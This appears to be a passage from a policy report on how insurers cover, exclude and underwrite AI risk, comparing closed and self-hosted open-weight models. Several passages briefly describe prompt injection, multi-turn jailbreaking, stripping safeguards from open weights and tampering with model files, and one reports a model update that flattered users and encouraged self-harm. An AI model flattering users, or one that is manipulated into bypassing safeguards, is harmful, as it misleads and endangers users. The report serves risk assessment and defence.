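However, an exclusion may be harder to enforce when a company hosts its own model. In the US, the policyholder usually has to show that a loss falls within the policy, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. If an employee drafted a faulty report with a self-hosted model that keeps no logs, the insurer may not be able to prove that AI was involved. With a closed model, the provider may also have a record. This difference matters less for customer-facing chatbots, because customers can save the conversation. It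 also matters less under Berkley's wording, because an allegation of AI use is enough to trigger the exclusion. ProgramBusiness notes that courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit in which only some of the allegations concern AI.

### State approval and the number of policies affected

American states regulate insurance, so an insurer that wants a new exclusion generally files the wording in each state. Some states must approve a form before the insurer uses it, while others let the insurer use it first and may object later. Officials check mainly whether the wording is lawful, clear and fair to the buyer. They do not normally decide which risks an insurer should accept or consider whether an exclusion would make AI use safer. They also have many forms to review, as insurers filed over 40,000 on all subjects between 1 January and 21 April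 2026, and 38% of them were exclusions, according to Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026).

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Given what officials check, the high rate is weak evidence of whether they think the exclusions are wise.

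These rules apply to admitted insurers, meaning those licensed by a state. A business that cannot get cover from them can turn to surplus lines insurers, which specialize in unusual risks and mostly do not have to file their forms. According to the Big I, some of these insurers were already excluding AI before Verisk's forms arrived. No public count includes them.

The best count of the filings comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, in 49 states and the District of Columbia, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. New filings peaked at 413 in February. An insurer that files one form in forty states presumably creates forty records, so the number of insurers is much smaller. CSIS puts the number at more than 60 for 2026.

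A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion, which it may then attach to every policy, to a few, or to none. The title of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) suggests a count of policies, but the article's figure is the same 2,369 records. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers as silent on AI.

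Insurers have commercial reasons to limit AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects them to spread quickly, but says that policies with broad AI exclusions are harder to sell now that nearly every business uses AI. Large brokers also oppose broad exclusions. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026) and said that there had been very few claims so far. Brokers work for the buyers of insurance and have an interest in keeping policies broad.

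### Affirmative cover

Companies that lose silent cover can sometimes buy affirmative cover instead. Most of it takes one of these forms:

- Liability insurance for AI mistakes. The specialist firms Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) arrange policies that other insurers stand behind. They pay when, for example, an AI agent gives false information and a customer sues.

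- A performance guarantee. A company promises its customers that an AI system will reach a stated level of accuracy, and the reinsurer Munich Re backs the promise. Munich Re has sold this product, aiSure, since 2018.

- An addition to an existing policy. Axa XL and Coalition have extended cyber policies to some AI losses, and CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its products in June 2026.

CSIS finds that limits top out at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder, small amounts by the standards of corporate insurance. Fenwick says the products are not yet widely adopted. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters tools for assessing AI risk, likewise said that most companies had not bought an AI policy.

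*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed map of this market. It lists 55 threats, from false chatbot answers to fraud using faked video, and 26 insurance items, made up of 14 affirmative products, six older kinds of insurance and six sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and item, three people separately judged whether the public material pointed to affirmative cover, silent cover, an exclusion or no position.

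| Judgment | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position or not applicable | 969 | – |

Leung and colleagues coded what insurers state in public and did not examine the contracts that customers sign, so their counts do not show that insurers cover AI more often than they exclude it. If a product page mentions "hallucination", they count that as affirmative coverage, even if the policy has conditions that would defeat most claims. They call their affirmative count an upper bound. Their rule for exclusions is stricter. They coded Verisk's forms as excluding only three threats, although they think the words "arising out of" could exclude many more. Berkley's form excludes 39 threats.

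The count also gives every product the same weight. AIUC, a startup, has 44 affirmative combinations. Verisk's forms have three exclusions, but any insurer that uses ISO wording can attach them, so those three could affect far more companies.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, adapted a table from the broker Aon that suggests the opposite. It sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The two results differ partly because Aon looked at ordinary corporate policies, while more than half of the items Leung and colleagues studied are products designed for AI. Aon's table also seems to count a risk as excluded when a policy was never meant to cover it, whereas Leung and colleagues put such cases in a separate group.

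Two of the 55 threats are especially relevant to downloaded models. One is "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved, such as an open-weight model that an engineer runs on a work laptop. No product affirmatively covers shadow AI, and several exclusions apply to it. The other is lack of provenance, where a company cannot establish where a model came from, as with a model fine-tuned by an anonymous hobbyist. Leung and colleagues found that most positions on this threat were silent.

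The choice of model can affect the price of affirmative cover from at least one company, Testudo. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that Testudo can quote a price within an hour from broad facts about the customer, including its "base model provider". He did not explain whether an open-weight model raises or lowers the price, or how Testudo treats a company that has no provider because it downloaded the weights. Access to cover may also depend on where a model runs. Leung and colleagues list AI cover that Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re provide through a Google Cloud program. A company could presumably use this cover while running an open-weight model on Google's machines, but not while running the same model on its own servers.

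### Exclusions for the failure of an upstream model

An insurer willing to cover one company's chatbot may still fear accumulation risk, the chance that a single faulty model will produce claims from thousands of companies at once. It could cap the total it pays for such an event, or exclude losses that result from a failure by the company supplying the model. Leung and colleagues predict the second type, which they call provider-event exclusions, but they found none in use, so the effect on open-weight models can only be inferred.

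To apply such an exclusion, an insurer would have to show that the supplier caused the fault. With a closed model, the insurer may be able to point to a specific event, such as a change the provider made on a particular day, followed by customer complaints and the provider's published explanation. Leung and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish service status pages and reports on past failures.

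Downloaded weights don't change unless someone changes them, so there may be no event at all. A flaw could go unnoticed in the file from the day of its release. In the heating shop example, the advice to leave a paraffin heater on overnight could have come from the developer's original training, the fine-tuner's customer-service data, the software maker's instructions, or an old product manual that the shop loaded into the system. Only the first is clearly an upstream failure. It is unclear whether the fine-tuner also counts as a supplier, and whether a model that the shop has altered still counts as someone else's.

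An investigator could put the customer's question to the original weights and then to the shop's version. If both usually recommend leaving the heater on, the fault probably came from the original model. If only the shop's version does, someone introduced the fault later. The test requires the exact question and any earlier messages, the version of the weights, the instructions and documents the model received, and its settings. The investigator would also need to repeat the test many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Public weights make this test possible, whereas a closed model may have been withdrawn by its provider. Without the shop's logs, though, the investigator would be guessing at most of the inputs.

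The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs would tend to help the policyholder. An upstream exclusion could therefore give companies that host their own models a reason to keep fewer records, unless the insurer also made record-keeping a condition of cover.

### How exclusions could change what companies do

The first section's example of an AI system that could cause $5 million of harm illustrates the financial effect. If a firm has silent cover at a premium that ignores AI, it pays nothing extra in insurance or expected losses to run the system. An exclusion leaves the firm uninsured for harm the system causes. The firm with $50 million in assets then has reason to buy the safety control, or to give up the system if it is worth less than the $80,000 a year that the control and the remaining risk would cost. The firm with $600,000 in assets still would not buy the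 control.

The exclusion therefore makes the larger firm more careful and barely affects the smaller one. It also leaves the smaller firm's victims worse off, because the insurer no longer pays and they can recover at most $600,000. The numbers are the same for open-weight and closed models, so neither firm has a reason to switch.

Even the larger firm will respond only if it knows about the exclusion. Kenneally believes that many companies have lost cover for AI without noticing. Outside pressure could alert them to the loss.

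**Customers.** Businesses often refuse to deal with a supplier that cannot prove it has insurance. CSIS gives the example of 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance, so the ships had nowhere to unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. AI has no equivalent checkpoint. Businesses usually prove they are insured with a certificate that lists policies and limits but seldom mentions exclusions. Gallagher finds that most construction contracts do not address AI either, so a builder whose policy excludes AI can still satisfy a customer's check, or believe that it has.

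Berkley's AI exclusion applies to directors and officers cover, so a company's leaders could have to pay for their own defence if shareholders sue them over AI. That gives them a personal reason to ask how the company uses AI.

Lenders commonly require business borrowers to stay insured. A bank could also require that the policy have no AI exclusion, but there is no documented case of a bank doing so.

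There is little evidence that exclusions have changed the use of AI, and most of it comes from surveys. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI threats, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. These answers show that companies want cover, but not that the lack of it has stopped them from using AI. In a survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market in London, 86% of underwriters expected their clients to use more AI over the next two to three years.

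American contractors' use of AI grew while the exclusions spread. Rosanes cites a survey by the software company ServiceTitan in which 38% of contractors reported a measurable effect of AI on their business in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, exclusion records rose from zero to more than 2,000. Adoption might have grown faster without the exclusions, but the survey did not test that.

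There is even less evidence of what companies actually did. Insurers' filings record only the behavior of insurers. No company has publicly reported dropping an AI system because of an exclusion, let alone switching between open-weight and closed models. It is also early, since policies usually run for a year and insurers normally add exclusions at renewal. Some companies have yet to reach their first renewal under the new forms, and few have had a claim refused.

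CSIS predicts that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, but its own account of supplier contracts gives some reason to doubt this. It finds that large companies routinely report accepting terms from AI providers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because otherwise they would have to go without the best models. If companies accept losses that their AI providers don't cover, they may also accept losses that their insurers exclude.

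A customer could change this by requiring suppliers to have insurance that covers AI. A supplier whose policy excluded AI would then have to persuade its insurer to remove the exclusion or buy a policy that explicitly covers AI. Either way, an underwriter would have a reason to ask which model the supplier runs.

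## What do insurers require, and can they check it when a company runs its own model?

To cover a company's AI, an underwriter has to find out what the company runs, decide which precautions to require, and check that they are in place. Most insurers are still working out what to ask. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes an interviewee, Leledakis, who cannot confirm that AI governance is yet a standard or decisive criterion in underwriting. He calls its role "directional rather than formalized". He is starting to see insurers look for human involvement in AI decisions and for call-back checks, in which staff phone a person back before acting on a request that might be a deepfake.

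### Application forms and inventories

Some insurers now ask about AI on their application forms. According to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, Philadelphia Indemnity asks applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from "artificial intelligence software/services", and whether they use generative AI to produce original content, including for advertising or branding. The form doesn't meaningfully define either term.

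If the heating-equipment shop were American and filled in this form, it could truthfully answer that none of its revenue comes from AI, because it sells heaters. It might also answer that it produces no original content with AI, if it thought the question was about advertisements and not its chatbot's replies to customers. The insurer would then not know that the shop runs a chatbot that gives safety advice, let alone that the chatbot is an open-weight model on the shop's own server.

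A company can lose its cover by giving a wrong answer on its insurance application, so Law360 advises applicants to agree a definition of AI with the insurer in writing, date each answer, and say so when a supplier will not disclose whether it uses AI. The dates matter most for companies that run their own models, because an answer that was true in January may be false in March if the company has swapped its model. Unless the policy requires the company to report changes, the insurer will not learn of the swap until the next renewal.

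An insurer would learn much more from a list of every AI tool in use, which underwriters call a system inventory. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, a state regulator, asks for such a list in a questionnaire. For each tool, the organization gives the name, the purpose and any vendor. It also states whether the tool runs in the cloud, on its own premises or both, and whether the licence is an enterprise licence, a subscription, or free or open source. This is a regulator's form, not an insurance application, but an insurer could identify most self-hosted open-weight models by copying the questions about where the tool runs and how it is licensed. The insurer would also need to ask for the model's version and any changes the organization has made to it, because the entry for each tool doesn't cover them.

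An inventory can list only what the company knows about. techUK (2026), a British trade association, reports that organizations already use AI built into other companies' products without being fully aware of it.

### What a thorough underwriter would ask

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe what underwriters ought to ask before they cover an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as issuing refunds as well as answering questions. The contributors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, and the lead author is the Cristian Trout whose two-step test the first section described. Their questions fall under three headings:

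- The system. Does it deal with customers or only with staff? Does it recommend actions or carry them out? How much human oversight is there, and how open-ended is its task?

- The people. Who is responsible for AI risk, how well do they understand the technology, what power do they have, and what is their track record?

- The records. Can the company show which version of the system ran when, and that it can go back to an earlier one? Does it keep the results of tests before launch, a log of incidents since, and figures on how often staff overrule the system?

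A good answer from the responsible person might mention the "rule of two", under which an AI agent should have permission to do at most two of three things: read material from strangers, see private data, and either contact the outside world or make important changes inside the company. The heating shop's assistant reads messages from strangers and can look up their orders, so it should not also be able to cancel orders by itself. Otherwise a cleverly written message could trick it into cancelling another customer's order. An underwriter can check these permissions without knowing anything about the model, and the check is the same for closed and open-weight models.

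Trout and colleagues list no questions about whether the weights are open or who hosts them. This is reasonable for many risks, since the harm an agent can do depends largely on what the company has connected it to. But it leaves a gap for risks that come from the weights, such as a hidden fault that somebody introduced before the company downloaded them.

They also want underwriters to rely more on tests and less on questionnaires, which give an annual snapshot of a system that may change every month. A benchmark puts a standard set of questions to many models so that underwriters can compare the scores. A performance evaluation measures how often one system fails at its job, such as how often the shop's assistant gives wrong advice about heaters. In red teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave, often over a long conversation, because a model that refuses a bad request at first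 may comply by the tenth attempt. In chaos testing, testers break one part of a complicated system to see whether the rest keeps working.

Some specialist insurance firms already do part of this checking. Armilla says its underwriters set prices based on a technical review of each system. Such a review can reveal that a company has fine-tuned its model badly, which Testudo's one-hour quoting process would probably miss.

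### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1 is the most detailed public set of precautions from a firm that sells AI insurance. AIUC develops it for agents built on language models. A company that passes gets a certificate for a named system, not the whole company. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the full text of the July 2026 release as an annex.

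AIUC sorts its 51 current requirements into six areas of risk:

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data out of another customer's answers |
| Security | 10 | Stop agents from acting beyond their authority; filter inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Test before launch; block harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Reduce false statements; restrict the tools an agent can use |
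| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures; vet model suppliers; keep logs |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons |

The requirements depend on the system. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that an internal agent with little access to data has to meet fewer controls than a customer service agent that can see sensitive records. CompliancePoint, a consultancy that helps companies with AI standards, estimates that an organization that already has AI governance in place can get certified in five to ten weeks.

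Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check the company's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests itself and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts twelve months, but the company must pass new tests at least every three months to keep it. Six requirements call for these tests, covering attacks on the system, harmful answers, off-topic answers, other risks the company has identified, false statements, and misuse of tools. The heating shop's assistant would be tested on the paraffin heater question only if somebody had included advice about heaters, either as "high-risk advice" or as a risk specific to the shop.

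Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other frameworks, and disclose that three of the contributors, including Trout, work for AIUC. ISO 42001, an international management standard, doesn't mention false statements by AI. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends ways to reduce them but is voluntary. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI covers them only under a general control for invalid outputs. Trout and colleagues find that only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on reaching set test scores. The trade-off is that the standard is narrower and more burdensome than the others, and changes every quarter.

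AIUC-1 has no separate rules for open-weight models, but several of its requirements affect companies that host their own. AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into core "shoulds" and supplemental "mays".

- On-premises processing. An earlier version, which CompliancePoint reproduces, required a company to set criteria for choosing a cloud provider and for processing data on its own premises. The July 2026 version asks only for documentation of how the company stores data securely, with a comparison of cloud and on-premises processing as an example.

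- Upstream model suppliers. The company should assess whoever supplied its model, including how the supplier handles data and security, and keep the evidence. AIUC suggests reviewing the supplier's certifications and contacting references. This works for a closed provider with a sales department. A hobbyist who published a fine-tuned model under a username has neither certifications nor references.

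- The deployment environment. The company should control who can call the model and encrypt the traffic. Securing the computers that host the model is only a "may". So are checking that nobody has tampered with the model file and scanning the file for malicious code.

- Logs. The company should record inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store them with suitable access controls. Making the logs tamper-evident, so that an auditor can tell if somebody has altered or deleted an entry, is a "may".

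- Dangerous capabilities. For cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, the core evidence is the results of the model developer's own tests. If the company has fine-tuned the model since, those results describe a different model from the one it runs.

As a result, the heating shop could meet every core control for its deployment environment without checking that the weights it downloaded are the ones the developer published. The core controls probably omit this check because AIUC wrote the standard with closed models in mind. Customers of a closed provider never handle the model file, so a rule about checking it would not apply to most certified companies.

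Some insurers are said to look for human oversight, but AIUC makes it optional to flag high-risk answers for human review and treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control.

There is no public evidence that many insurers require AIUC-1 or any other AI certificate. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward companies for adopting any robust standard, which suggests that most insurers don't yet.

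### Closed and self-hosted models compared

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that testing the underlying model cannot show whether a company has properly controlled its own system. On this view, who made the model matters less than what the company has built around it. An insurer still needs evidence about both the model and the system around it, and some of that evidence is harder to get when the company runs the model itself. The table compares a typical closed deployment with a self-hosted one. Researchers have documented the technical differences, but the implications for insurers are largely inferred, because no insurer is known to have published rules for self-hosted models.

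| What the insurer wants to check | Closed model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How the company uses the model | The provider may hold a second set of records | Only the company has records |
| Filters on questions and answers | The provider runs some on its own servers | The company installs them and can switch them off |
| Fixes for known faults | The provider can update every customer at once | The company has to install the fix |
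| Whether the model is still the one tested | The provider may change or retire it | It stays the same until the company changes it |
| Where the weights came from | Usually one known developer | Possibly a chain of developers and fine-tuners |
| Malicious code in the model file | The company never opens the file | The company has to scan the file |
| Changes after certification | Instructions, tools and sometimes fine-tuning | All of these, and any change to the weights |

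Trout and colleagues want model providers and cloud companies to send their usage records directly to insurers, much as some haulage firms' vehicles send data on how they are driven. The records could include the model version, whether the customer has switched off the provider's filters, how often the provider blocks the customer's requests, and which tools the customer's agents use. If a customer service agent began giving more answers about finance, for example, that would suggest the company had started using it for something riskier. Trout and colleagues expect this data to make cover cheap enough for many more small and medium-sized firms to buy.

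A company that hosts its own model has no provider to supply any of this. If it rents the computers, the cloud company can probably confirm how much computing time it used, but not what people asked the model. The insurer would have to rely on an audit, the expensive method that Trout and colleagues hope to replace for smaller clients.

The gap is currently smaller than this suggests. The data-sharing arrangements are still a proposal, and closed providers may not have the conversations to share, because some offer to delete them immediately. AIUC-1 lists such an offer among the ways to protect confidential information, but a company that accepts it gives up an independent record that would have helped its insurer.

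A company that runs its own model could also make its records more credible. Software can link each log entry to the one before it, so that changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain, and the company could send a copy of the log to an outside firm every day. This would show whether anyone had altered the log, but it would not reveal a second copy of the model that the company runs without a log.

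Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable any filter that sits outside an open-weight model. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the weights. An insurer can check for missing safeguards by sending forbidden requests to the live system, a test that works equally well on closed models. If the system refuses the requests, the insurer learns only that the safeguards worked that day, whereas the provider of a closed model can keep at least some of its own filters running all year.

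**Updates.** In April 2025, outsiders found that OpenAI's updated GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. OpenAI could not have recalled those copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, likewise notes that a fix for an open-weight model reaches only the companies that choose to install it. An insurer could require a company to install fixes promptly as a condition of cover, as long as it knew which model the company was running.

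When a provider updates a model, an insurer's evidence about it can also become outdated. If testers examine a closed system in January and the provider replaces the model in February, the test results are about a system the customer no longer uses, even though the customer changed nothing. Providers often let customers stay on a specific version for a while (version pinning), but they eventually retire old versions. A company with its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

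An auditor can also check that a company's copy of the model is the version the testers approved by comparing the two files' checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file that changes if even one weight changes. For a closed model, the auditor has to trust the provider about which version answered a question. A matching checksum doesn't prove that customers are talking to the model in that file, so the auditor would also have to compare the live system's answers with the approved model's.

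**Provenance and unsafe files.** Casper and colleagues find that open-weight models tend to pass through more hands than closed ones, often in several countries, and that this makes it easier for one person to insert harmful behavior. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes how an attacker could alter a model's weights while a company stores or transfers them. Changing a few weights may have little noticeable effect, but changing more than some threshold can make the model behave very differently.

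The coalition recommends that companies record where each model came from, fix the exact versions of the software they use, and accept only model files with a valid digital signature. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the publisher, who may be an unknown fine-tuner, is honest or competent. A model file can also carry malicious code that runs when somebody opens it. Software can scan for such code, as it does with email attachments. These are cheap checks that an insurer could easily ask a small company to do, and both the signature and the scan leave a record that an auditor can inspect.

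A company that hosts its own model could pass its tests, get certified, and fine-tune the model the following week, and the next test might be three months away. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so even a well-meaning company could make its system less safe without noticing.

AIUC-1 requires the company to decide which changes need approval and to name someone responsible for each. AIUC's examples include choosing a different model, removing a safeguard, or making a change that moves test scores by 10% or more. AIUC goes further in its consultation response, where it says changes such as fine-tuning, new safety settings and a move to different hosting should prompt a fresh assessment of the affected parts. But the company has to report the change, and if it hosts the model itself, nobody else can notice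 it.

A company using a closed model can also invalidate its certification without the insurer knowing, by rewriting the assistant's instructions or letting it issue refunds. Self-hosting makes this problem worse.

Cloud companies and specialist services also host many open-weight models and charge for each request. As a third party, the host could keep records and confirm which version of a model a company used, but the company gives up some of the privacy and control that lead companies to host their own models.

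### Models that outsiders can test

One large advantage of open weights for insurers is that anyone can test them. Casper and colleagues observe that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most capable ones. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behavior and attack the model with the same tools real attackers would use. Without needing permission, an insurer could test the ten most popular open-weight models once and use the results for every client that runs one of them unmodified.

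The most capable closed models may be moving the other way. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of vetted partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re, the reinsurance arm of the broker Gallagher, describes this as a fourth category of model, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. Gallagher Re warns that if such releases become normal and exclude independent evaluators, insurers will have no sound basis for setting prices, which "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both" (summarized in Risk & Insurance, *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, 2026).

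Outsiders can sometimes test a model that is available only to vetted partners. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Mythos and published its findings. Its study of cyberattacks is not much help to an insurer that wants to know whether a customer service agent will give dangerous advice. Restricted release therefore limits the outside evidence available to insurers but doesn't always eliminate it, and most businesses don't depend on models restricted in this way.

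Even when everyone can test a model, the results may say little about insurance losses. Gallagher Re identifies five gaps between ordinary benchmarks and what an underwriter needs:

1. Benchmarks measure performance, not behavior. A model with a high score can still invent facts, misread instructions or make inconsistent decisions, and these are the mistakes that lead to lawsuits.

2. Developers increasingly train models on material from the benchmarks, which raises the scores without making the models more reliable.

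3. Narrow tests encourage developers to build models that behave alike. An insurer may then find that many of its clients have the same weakness.

4. Current tests don't measure whether several clients' systems would fail at the same time.

5. People can put an effectively unlimited range of requests to a deployed system, and fixed safeguards cannot cover them all.

Many scores are also so close together near the maximum that an underwriter cannot use them to tell a good risk from a bad one. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95% on a set of advanced science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98% on a programming test.

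Access to the weights helps with some of these gaps. A tester can run private questions on its own computers, so the developer cannot see them or train on them. The tester can also build several typical systems on the same weights and count how often they make the same mistake, which helps in assessing accumulation risk. Access to the weights does not, however, narrow the range of requests that customers can make.

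The advantage also shrinks once a company modifies the model. Thousands of people may have tested the original Llama or Qwen weights, but nobody outside the heating shop's supply chain has tested the version that a hobbyist trained on customer-service conversations. If the shop fine-tunes it again in private, only the shop can provide access. The insurer is then in roughly the same position as with a closed model, except that it needs permission from its own client. It could make access to the modified weights a condition of cover, which it cannot demand from Anthropic or OpenAI on behalf of a small customer.

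### What a safer system saves in premium

Even if an insurer can check a precaution, a company will take it only if the benefit is worth the cost. Trout and colleagues suggest how insurers might turn the evidence into a price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

They call the formula schematic and give no figures for it. The figures below are invented for a company like the heating shop.

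| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of an incident | $250,000 |
| Probability | Expected incidents per unit of use | 0.02 |
| Exposure | Units of use in the year | 2 |
| System factor | Adjustment for the system's design and safeguards | 0.8 or 1.2 |
| Sector factor | Adjustment for the industry | 1 |
| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for the chance that one fault affects many clients | 1.1 |
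| Profit margin | The insurer's share of the premium | 0.1 |

Multiplying severity, probability and exposure gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The accumulation loading raises this to $11,000, and dividing by 0.9 to allow for the insurer's profit gives about $12,200 before the system factor. A company with good safeguards and a factor of 0.8 pays about $9,800, while one with poor safeguards and a factor of 1.2 pays about $14,700. The difference is about $4,900, or a third of the higher premium. A discount of that size is plausible, since Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security.

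Until there are enough claims to measure these terms, Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability from performance evaluations and use red teaming to judge how bad an incident could get. They would like to measure exposure directly from use, such as the number of requests. A closed provider already counts requests to bill for them. A self-hosting company would have to set up a way to count them and persuade the insurer to trust it.

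To earn the lower factor, the company would probably need to keep proper logs and pay for tests every quarter. Storing a small shop's conversations costs very little, but someone has to set up the logging, protect the records and read them when something goes wrong. The tests are likely to cost more. Risk & Insurance reports that running one broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, cost just under $5,000. At that price, four runs a year would cost almost $20,000, about four times the saving.

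This comparison is probably too pessimistic for the shop, which needs a few hundred questions about heaters and orders rather than a broad examination of the model's abilities. Running a small model on its own server also costs little. But experts have to write the questions and judge the answers. If they charge $100 an hour, the $4,900 premium saving pays for 49 hours a year, or about 12 hours a quarter, with nothing left for the logs or the auditor. The saving alone might cover a modest set of tests, but not AIUC-1's full program.

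Testing makes more financial sense for a company that uses a system more, because the cost of testing rises much more slowly than use. A company with twelve units of exposure instead of two would save about $29,300 a year from the same difference in the system factor, which could pay for serious testing. A company may also have other reasons to pay for testing, such as a large deductible or customers who ask for proof. Armilla tells AI vendors that their customers want proof of insurance before they sign.

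If the factors reflect the true risk, the better safeguards prevent about $4,000 of expected losses a year for the small shop. Spending $20,000 to prevent those losses would be wasteful unless the tests also prevented harm that the policy doesn't cover. So regulation has not necessarily failed when an insurer doesn't get a company to run quarterly tests. For a company this small, a few cheap precautions may be enough, such as checking the model file, keeping a log, and making the assistant pass safety questions to a person.

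The insurer faces a similar limit. Its margin on the $9,800 premium is about $980, and the formula has no separate term for expenses, so ten hours spent checking the shop's claims at $100 an hour would use up the profit. The insurer could add the cost to the premium, but this would reduce the saving meant to persuade the shop to take precautions.

An insurer that decides not to check could charge every company $12,200, in which case careful companies would pay about $2,400 too much and careless ones about $2,400 too little. Careful companies would then have a reason to leave, and the insurer would keep the worst risks. Alternatively, it could apply the factor of 1.2 to any company that cannot supply independent evidence. Companies that host their own models would be the most likely to pay this higher rate. Such a company could then save up to $4,900 a year by moving to a closed provider that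 shares its records with the insurer, even if its own system was just as safe. Nobody has documented an insurer that prices this way.

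## Has insurer pressure reduced harm in buildings, workplaces and cars?

Insurers have covered AI for too short a time for anyone to measure whether they make its use safer. They have covered fires, storms, injuries at work and car crashes for a century or more, and economists have studied some of the results. These studies offer good evidence that many precautions work, but much less evidence that insurers are the reason people adopted them.

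### Fire and electrical standards

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when electric wiring was a new cause of fires. UL writes safety standards and tests products against them. Insurers also formed the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts the US electrical code. No general law requires a product to carry UL's mark, but Trout and colleagues describe how it became nearly compulsory. Insurers and retailers looked for it, and the electrical code then required some equipment to be certified by UL or a similar body.

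Their best example of a result is a circuit breaker that cuts the power when it detects sparking in a damaged wire. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the electrical code required the device from 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. American home fires involving an electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of 27%.

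The device can't account for all of that drop, because the code mainly affects new wiring and most homes are old. Insurers' contribution is even harder to estimate, because they no longer fund UL and nobody has measured how many fires there would have been if they had never founded it.

### Grading schedules and building codes

ISO, which drafts most standard US policy forms, scores each community's fire service, water supply and emergency communications out of 105.5 points, using a system that descends from a 1915 insurers' schedule. Since 1995 it has also graded building codes and their enforcement. Property insurers use both scores to set premiums.

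Czajkowski and Simmons (2013) explain in *Convective Storm Vulnerability* how the building code grades work. To get one, a town must have a building department, adopt a code, review plans, inspect sites and train its staff. ISO then awards points for how well the town does these things, and a third of the points are for the training, certification and experience of the people who enforce the code. Grades run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and towns that don't qualify or take part are unclassified.

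A homeowner with an excellent roof in a badly graded town can lower that part of the premium only by persuading the council to improve its building department. ISO argues in its *National Building Code Assessment Report* that lower premiums and smaller losses nonetheless give communities strong incentives to adopt and enforce good codes. The grades suggest a weaker effect. When Czajkowski and Simmons wrote, after almost two decades of grading, only 18% of graded US communities were in the top three grades. About 60% of Missouri's zip codes had no grade, although 84% of the population lived in the graded ones.

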